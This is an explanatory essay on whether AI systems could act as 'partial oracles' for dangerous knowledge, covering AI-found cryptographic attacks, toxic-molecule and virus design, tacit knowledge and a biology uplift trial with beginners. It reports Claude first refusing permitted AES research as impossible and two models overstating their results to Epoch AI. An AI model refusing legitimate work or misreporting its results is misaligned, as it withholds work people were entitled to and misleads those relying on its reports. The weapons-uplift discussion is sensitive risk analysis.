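Nielsen argues that an oracle with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would still know surprisingly little medicine, because how the human body works depends on accidents of evolution, ancestry and environment. From pure theory, the oracle might deduce that something like DNA was possible, but it would need observations to learn that human beings are made with it. The same is true of the climate, psychology and much of astronomy, where the laws of nature allow many outcomes and only observation shows which one occurred.

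Some facts can never be observed. Light from sufficiently distant galaxies cannot reach us, so no telescope can show what is there, as the astronomer Martin Rees explains in Prospect. Other facts require better instruments. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that scientists exhaust what they can learn with one generation of equipment and then need more powerful equipment. He also argued that each answer raises new questions, so science has no fixed list of questions that an oracle could finish.

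None of this shows how much observation a very intelligent system would need. Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have arrived at nuclear weapons by thought alone, because it would have needed many experiments before the possibility seemed plausible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough to suggest that huge explosions might be possible. Nobody at the time could explain what powered it, and a century earlier Isaac Newton had supposed that angels pushed comets into it. Nielsen accepted that very clever reasoners can sometimes deduce a great deal from little evidence. But a reasoner who suspected that nature had some enormous source of energy would still be far from knowing how to release energy from uranium.

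### How much can thought do alone?

Two episodes in the study of the planets show how scientists use theory and experiment together. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet could be pulling it off course, and in 1846 observers pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky and found Neptune. Mercury's elliptical orbit also turned by 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, more per century than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers proposed another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy.

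In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Michael Nielsen*, Nielsen discusses how astronomers proposed unseen planets to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. The reasoning succeeded for Uranus, leading to the discovery of Neptune, but failed for Mercury, and he thinks nobody could have known which would be which without looking. Einstein could still make a lot of progress by reasoning alone. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while Einstein's earlier special theory of relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, so he could see the conflict without any new experiment. When he had his new theory, general relativity, he could test it at once against Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had measured the discrepancy decades before.

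An AI system could do the same wherever people have already collected the observations. It would be strongest in fields where the theories are accurate but nobody has fully worked out their consequences. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, was implicit in the theory of computation of the 1930s, but nobody found it until the 1970s. But Nielsen wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, physicists could not yet derive even the standard equations of fluid flow from the quantum theory of water.

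In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. He asks how much more a task would yield if intelligence increased and everything else stayed the same. Beyond some point, the answer may be very little, because other obstacles remain. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Particle physicists have plenty of ideas but lack data from larger accelerators. Chaotic systems are hard to predict. Laws, institutions and habits also slow things down, as when a new drug has to go through clinical trials.

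Suppose a research project takes ten years, six for thinking and four for experiments. A system that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years for the experiments, making the project only two and a half times as fast. To finish sooner, it would have to speed up the experiments or do fewer of them.

Amodei expects intelligence to do some of this over time, for instance by finding laboratory methods that replace slow work on animals, and he forecasts much faster progress in biology. Nielsen similarly thinks superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones, some of which later systems might remove. Robots, for example, could collect data faster and on a far larger scale than people do. He sees a small version of this pattern among programmers, who can now build a prototype with AI in three hours instead of three weeks. Many are now short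 of good design ideas, which they used to have time to think up while writing the code.

The two men therefore disagree less than people usually do on this question, with some expecting a superintelligence to deduce everything and others thinking the need for experiments will hold it back. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides. Structural biologists were shocked by how well it worked, but it learned from around 180,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades and several billion dollars measuring. Nielsen told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the AI was only a small part of the total investment.

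Clinical trials and ethics committees, one of Amodei's limits, offer less protection against dangerous technologies than his other limits do. They slow down people who want to sell a medicine, but a person who wants to do harm can ignore them. The physical limits are harder to evade, because an attacker who needs an experiment still has to perform it and wait for any cells to grow.

### Most possible technologies will never exist

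A system that knew all the laws of nature would still have to work out most of their consequences. Computer scientists have had a basic theory of what computers can do since the 1930s, and they are still discovering its consequences. Nielsen expects the same of physics, where researchers keep finding new phases of matter beyond solids, liquids and gases.

The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations. If a technology consists of ten different components chosen from a list of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible choices, ignoring the order and the many ways of joining them. A system that tested a billion every second would finish in about five hours. With a list of 1,000 components, the number of choices rises to about 2.6 × 10^23, and the same search would take more than eight million years. Real technologies allow far more variation, which is why Nielsen thinks people will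 never invent most possible technologies.

A complete oracle would know every possible technology, but an actual AI system would have to search, and what it found would depend on where people told it to look. For example, a dye manufacturer and an army could start from the same chemistry textbook and end up with quite different products. Nielsen therefore rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path, at least beyond its early stages.

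As with Ice-9, the low odds of a chance discovery give less protection against someone who is looking. Most researchers have no reason to search for the cheapest way to kill a great many people, so the fact that they have not found it is only weak evidence that a deliberate search would fail. A capable AI system could make that search much faster for anyone who managed to direct it.

### A partial oracle is enough

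The argument about recipes for ruin requires only a partial oracle, not an omniscient one. A partial oracle is an advisor some way ahead of human science in one dangerous field, and it might know no more than people do about everything else.

In 1933, Leo Szilard did not know which element could sustain his nuclear chain reaction. Physicists in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons the next year but misunderstood the results. Chemists in Berlin did not find evidence that uranium atoms were splitting until the end of 1938. An advisor that knew in 1933 that uranium atoms could split would have put Szilard five years ahead of everyone else. It would not have needed to know the structure of DNA, how to make a transistor or what the weather would be like the following week, or to be good at predicting its own answers.

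Szilard would still have lacked the material for a bomb, however much the advisor knew about other subjects. In Bostrom's world of easy nukes, the same narrow advice would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

How far ahead the advisor must be depends on the technology. If the nearest recipe for ruin requires physics that people would not otherwise discover for a thousand years, an advisor 20 years ahead would not help find it. If it requires only an unnoticed combination of published results, a very small lead might be enough. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

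A partial oracle would also make mistakes, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. Anyone who followed its advice would often have to test it, which takes time and might attract attention. But a partial oracle could be more dangerous in one respect. If it was ahead only in the chemistry of poisons, it might know of a poison but not the antidote, which a complete oracle would know if there was one.

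## What dangerous knowledge have AI systems discovered so far?

No one has reported an AI system finding a recipe for ruin, but by late 2026 several systems had found things that specialists did not know and that could be used to do harm. The clearest cases come from cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Cryptography is also the field most like the thought experiment, because an attacker who learns how to break a code needs only a computer to use that knowledge. A broken code could expose the secrets of billions of people, but it would not kill 90 per cent of humanity.

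### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. An international team designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one. The US standards agency, NIST, had been considering HAWK as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

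Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers gave the problem to a team of AI agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which HAWK is based. The researcher mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents read the published research, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

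The agents had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but had not settled whether that was possible for HAWK. The attack roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving the strength reduces the work by far more than half. Cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, reduces the work from 2^128 steps to its square root, 2^64.

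Anthropic ran the full attack only on HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge. By one standard measure, the number of operations in the attack's main step fell from about 2^62 to 2^38, a factor of nearly 17 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The larger versions meant for real use are still impractical to attack. Doubling their key size would restore their intended strength but reduce their efficiency, which was HAWK's main attraction. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. HAWK was not in use, so nobody had to replace it.

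The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), considers the result important but notes that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. Green thinks too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Experts had found serious flaws late in NIST's reviews before, including one that let them break another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK may therefore be better evidence that the scheme had received little scrutiny than that Claude understands lattices deeply.

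Claude made less progress against AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data. The version it studied scrambles each message in ten rounds, and Claude improved an attack on a weakened form with seven. At first Claude refused to try, on the grounds that an improvement was impossible. A researcher sent it a few short messages asking for original work, and within about a week it had an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. The work also cost about $100,000. But the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

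Green expects ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes. Designers can make ciphers like AES as messy as they like, which leaves little structure to exploit. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the person who holds the key. People have found only a handful of such problems, and the structure that makes them useful may also help an attacker break the scheme.

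### The RSA records

RSA, an older public-key system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that produce it. Researchers measure progress by factoring a published list of challenge numbers. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to factor one with 260 digits, or 862 bits. The previous record dated from February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Lu's record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.

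Neither record required a new factoring method. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. Scientific American notes that Lu's number is tiny compared with those in modern use. *New RSA number factored* (Cook) estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Websites now generally use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. But Weis said that many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use.

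The HAWK attack revealed a weakness nobody knew about, while the RSA records made a known method cheaper and easier to run. Both matter to Nielsen's argument, because a recipe for ruin has to be possible, cheap and simple. An AI system could bring such a recipe closer by discovering something new, or by saving months of skilled engineering on something experts already understood.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

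In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted a conjecture about how hard some problems must be. One of these problems, called 3-SAT, is to decide whether any setting of a row of switches satisfies every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting satisfies the rule if it puts at least one of the three in its named position. Computer scientists can translate many practical problems into 3-SAT, from chip design to scheduling. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, but 300 switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

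Some methods are faster than trying every setting, but the known ones still take exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT with n switches needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. Better methods might reduce the exponent, but not below about cn.

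On 16 October, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes this. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model worked without human input and produced 14 million tokens, which are short chunks of text. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to clarify the explanation. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Both companies had their results checked with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. People found OpenAI's argument harder to follow. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), so he and other specialists helped prepare a clearer one.

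The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a less important factor, the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm grows no faster than

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction falls to one half only when n reaches 2^256. That is a puzzle with about 10^77 switches.

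Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did a more exact calculation using the parameters OpenAI chose. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) shows that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables (the switches) or clauses (the rules). No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the new algorithm is no better than brute force on any real one.

The refutation does not break deployed encryption. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods engineers already use for 3-SAT puzzles. The algorithm also gives no faster way to solve many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A cipher's key may have only 128 bits, but a 3-SAT version of the cipher also needs variables for its intermediate steps, so even a much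 better algorithm could take longer than trying every key.

RSA shows that a system can survive a subexponential attack, one whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Mathematicians have had subexponential methods of factoring for decades, and people have responded by using longer keys. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening an assumption about how hard a problem is does not necessarily break a standard built on it.

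### A quantum attack that nobody can run

A more worrying result for encryption followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices containing results found by an internal research version of Claude. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST had adopted to protect against quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that cryptographers had assumed the lattice problems behind these standards were hard even for quantum computers, but that in theory they are not.

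The attack is useless in practice for now. Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to try it, and the number of operations needed is many times the number of atoms in the universe, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The algorithm's running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows roughly as n raised to some power of log n. This is far smaller than an exponential such as 2^n when n is large enough, but it may not be for smaller n. For example, if n is 1,024, then n^(log n) is 2^100, but n^((log n)^3) is 2^10,000, which is far more than 2^1,024. Someone might still find a faster version, and a spy who copies encrypted messages today can wait for one. The other three papers contain results that support the security of lattice-based encryption.

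These are only the published results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have found others and are keeping them private.

### Toxic molecules that nobody made

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes the best-known case in chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that designed possible medicines and normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be poisonous. For a conference on the misuse of science, researchers had it seek out toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, and others were new molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

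The researchers had worked on drug discovery for years without thinking much about misuse, and they were shocked by how easy the experiment was. They made none of the 40,000 molecules. These are a model's predictions, any of which could be wrong, and knowing a molecule's structure does not mean that a person could make it. Deadly chemicals already existed, but the experiment showed that a small company could search for more of them overnight with software it already had.

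The 2022 experiment made the dual-use problem in drug design much more widely known, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has since held a conference on AI. AI systems have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they can do now. However, a molecule that an AI system predicts is poisonous may still turn out not to be when tested.

### Viruses that worked, and a disputed enzyme

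Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). The models started from a small, harmless and well-studied phage. The team made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the original phage. This ability could be useful in treating infections.

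These viruses cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the models' training data. The experiment still showed that an AI system could write a whole working genome, though a very short one. About 19 out of 20 designs failed, and nobody could have known for certain which ones would work without testing them in a laboratory.

A larger search in September 2026 led to a dispute over credit. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen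 team had shared with Claude.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If the agents found the system independently, they did so in less than a day, when specialists had also found it but not yet published, though the case shows much less about what AI can discover alone if people steered them towards it. The system is so far only a pattern in a database, not a gene-editing tool, and there is no sign that it is dangerous.

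### Where AI systems still fall short

A list of successes can mislead, because companies tend to announce discoveries and not failed attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given. If all 372 came from the same list, it had failed on more than 3,000 others. An oracle would know which questions it could answer, but people using these systems have to try a problem to find out whether the AI can solve it.

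The research group Epoch AI tested a different kind of discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run experiments, and the work cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

 

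In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran a test closer to real research. They gave agents two questions on which the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting studies. Two questions are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. Still, both experiments suggest that AI systems are better at writing and running code than at choosing which idea to pursue or judging whether the result is any good.

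### Why fields with cheap checking come first

The HAWK attack was easy to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green thinks checking is the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than at producing real ones. Lean can help, but an expert still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

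A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. If each attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average cost of one confirmed discovery is

(a + v) / p

Suppose each attempt by an AI to make a discovery costs $1,000, one attempt in ten succeeds, and every attempt must be checked. A confirmed discovery then costs $10,100 on average if a check costs $10, and $510,000 if a check takes $50,000 of laboratory work. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, so that an attempt costs $100, the first figure falls to $1,100 but the second falls only to $501,000. Cheaper AI therefore reduces the cost of discovery much more in fields where checking is cheap. Models also tend to improve fastest in these fields, because developers can train them on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers.

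By this standard, mathematics and theoretical computer science now have something like a partial oracle. It fails on most of the hardest questions, but it has answered hundreds that specialists could not. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, has one too, although it is stronger against new public-key schemes than against ciphers such as AES. Software security is similar, because an attacker can run a program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company tested it on.

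AI systems may next make discoveries in parts of theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), the former physicist Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to complete a calculation in his old field. He chose it because physicists knew how to do it in principle, but it seemed to need too much computation. Claude finished it within about a month. The result is impressive, but it does not show that an AI system can discover a new law of nature, which someone would have to test by experiment or observation.

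AI systems in biology and chemistry are very good at proposing candidates but much less reliable at predicting which will work. AlphaFold is a partial exception, since scientists can use many of its predicted protein structures without measuring each one first. If models learn to predict toxicity or the behaviour of a whole virus as accurately, people will need fewer laboratory experiments to find something dangerous.

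## Is the right answer enough to build a weapon?

For some weapons, the answer is almost everything a user needs. An attack on a cipher or software is a set of instructions for a computer, and anyone with the instructions and a suitable machine can carry it out. Once Claude's agents had worked out how to break the weakened version of HAWK, running the attack took only a server and a few hours. Anyone who has such an attack can copy it for free, and later users need no more skill than the first.

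A physical weapon also needs materials, equipment and someone who can work with them. A person with a perfect design for a nuclear bomb but no fissile material cannot build one. In Bostrom's world of easy nukes, the same person could build one from materials found in every house.

Biology lies between these cases. A DNA sequence is information, like software, and living things copy themselves, so a person may need very little material to start. But somebody has to keep the cells alive, and people with the right instructions often fail at this.

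### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. For example, a baker can feel when dough is ready, but a recipe that describes the feeling is not much help to a beginner.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on this kind of skill. They interviewed American weapons designers, whose computer programs only approximated what happens in a nuclear explosion. Deciding whether a new design would work therefore took judgment, which designers developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense have been uninvented. People could make them again, but doing so would partly mean reinventing them. Their conclusion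 qualifies Bostrom's premise that people can never uninvent a technology.

History only partly supports the view that building a weapon takes skill as well as the right answer. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and they did not test their own until 1949. But the Soviets also had to find uranium and build reactors, so it is hard to know how much of the delay came from a lack of skill.

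Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about state biological weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over decades. Moving an established process to a new site could still take years, even with written protocols and help from people who had already made it work. She attributes much of the difficulty to organization. Secret programmes divide people into groups that are not allowed to talk to each other, so they cannot learn from each other's mistakes.

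These programmes are an imperfect guide to what a small group could do, because states wanted large quantities of a reliable weapon that an army could store and use. Someone who only wanted to do harm might settle for less. An oracle would also remove some of the difficulty of organizing the work, because one person could ask it every question without recruiting colleagues who might reveal the plan.

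### Aum Shinrikyo

The doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had many resources that a lone attacker lacks. Nielsen recounts that it began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their twenties and thirties, and some had scientific or technical expertise. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They started programmes to develop chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia where they could prospect for uranium.

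Nielsen calls the chemical and biological programmes "especially successful". He quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. A figure like that counts lethal doses and assumes that each one reaches a different person. The cult's attacks affected thousands of people but killed only dozens, and its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

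The cult had money, scientists and a willingness to kill, but still fell far short of its aims. It may have lacked the necessary skills, but it also rushed its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, because it expected a police raid. One case is not enough to tell which mattered more. Nielsen concludes from the case that most groups that want to end the world are not very competent, and he fears that superintelligence could greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

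### Bomb designs without the material

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known evidence that published knowledge can be enough, at least to design a weapon. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work to design a nuclear bomb using only open sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

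When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the experiment they would have run, and the laboratory's experts sent back an estimate of the result. In effect, the designers had a narrow oracle for experiments, which spared them much of the trial and error that teaches judgment. Nobody built the bomb, so the project did not test whether they had the practical skills to make one.

A few years later Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark in *The Curve of Binding Energy*, and it prompted at least two people, including the physicist Peter Zimmerman, to work out plausible designs. Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which saying a demon's true name summons it. It is also what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because hearing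 from an expert that a simple design existed was enough to make other people look for one.

As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built any of these bombs either, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get and an international treaty controls its distribution. The Livermore physicists did not have to obtain fissile material because their task was only to produce a design.

A state that already has the material and the factories can build another bomb cheaply. Nielsen cites an estimate that the B83, an American thermonuclear bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including its share of research and testing. That is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars.

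### How an oracle differs from a library

Nielsen thinks newer AI systems are much better than early ones at combining scattered sources into something a person can act on. For this reason, he thinks the common objection to worries about AI, that anyone can already search the scientific literature, was reasonable for early systems but is becoming less so. He also points out that combining published knowledge is much of what an outstanding scientist does.

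An oracle could also coach a beginner. Much tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because a picture conveys it better than words. If the oracle could see the beginner's workbench through a camera, it could point out what looked wrong and suggest what to try next. The beginner would still have to practise, and some skills would take weeks of repetition.

Coaching would help most when something went wrong. A written protocol describes what should happen, but there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, and a beginner often cannot tell what went wrong. Suppose the prankster who wants purple roses has enough dye for five batches, and each batch has a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. If an oracle's advice raises the chance for each batch to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one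 success rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. With unlimited dye, the prankster could keep trying without advice, so a good diagnosis matters most when materials are scarce or each attempt risks attracting attention.

The biggest difference between an oracle and a librarian is that an oracle might make the scarce material easier to get or unnecessary. Every nuclear bomb design in a library needs fissile material, so finding those designs more easily doesn't remove that need. An oracle that understood all of physics might know an easier way to make the material, or a different weapon that doesn't need it. Governments control the materials that known weapons require, so a new method could also use materials they don't control.

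Such a route may not exist, or it might require a machine as scarce as the fissile material itself. But if a practical route does exist, the scarcity of fissile material would protect much less against someone with an oracle than against someone with only published information.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can test the coaching part of this argument with real AI systems. They measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available sources, such as the internet. Most public studies have used written tests, and the few done in laboratories were short or had ten or fewer participants.

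*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

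The AI group began with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The group gained access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off.

The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

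| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The AI models made no detectable difference to the main result. They may have helped people grow cells, which the AI group did about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The second comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who dropped out. The researchers also compared several tasks, which makes a chance result more likely.

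The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Suppose that AI helped only with the cell task, raising success there from 55.3 to 68.8 per cent. If the overall success rate is the product of the rates for the three tasks, the internet group's five finishers would become about six, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

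After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or raised it a fair amount, but it probably did not triple it. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group. AI seems to have helped beginners get started and get further, even when they did not finish.

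The participants' conversations with the models suggest why AI did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

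The trial also showed that at least some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up from videos and practice than the historical cases might suggest. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor. Assembling DNA, which requires more reasoning about written information, was much harder than expected.

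Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so participants didn't have to buy anything secretly. Participants also did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project.

### What results from older models can still show

The best models of mid-2025 are now far behind, so the estimate of 1.42 does not measure how much AI can help a beginner today. The errors in assembling DNA are a particular reason for caution, because they came from the models rather than the participants' manual work, and better models are likely to make fewer of them. People have also had more than a year to get used to working with AI.

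Other findings should last longer. The internet group used no AI, so its results still indicate roughly what beginners can do without it, and later trials can be compared with them. The trial also found that beginners who used the models of 2025 gained little that the researchers could measure, even though those models already outscored experts on written questions about laboratory biology. Higher test scores since then therefore do not by themselves show that a beginner would now succeed.

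In a trial for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had people write virology protocols with or without help from AI. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. People who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. This benefit is much clearer than the one Hong and colleagues found, but the trial tested only written plans, and a plan with four critical errors would probably fail in a laboratory.

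### How developers judged their 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. CB-1 is roughly like coaching people through existing knowledge, while CB-2 is closer to an oracle that supplies new knowledge.

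Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model's weaknesses limit how well it can stand in for scarce human experts. The CB-1 judgment need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because the models are newer than those in the trial and a company deciding on safeguards has reason to act before anyone has shown that beginners can succeed.

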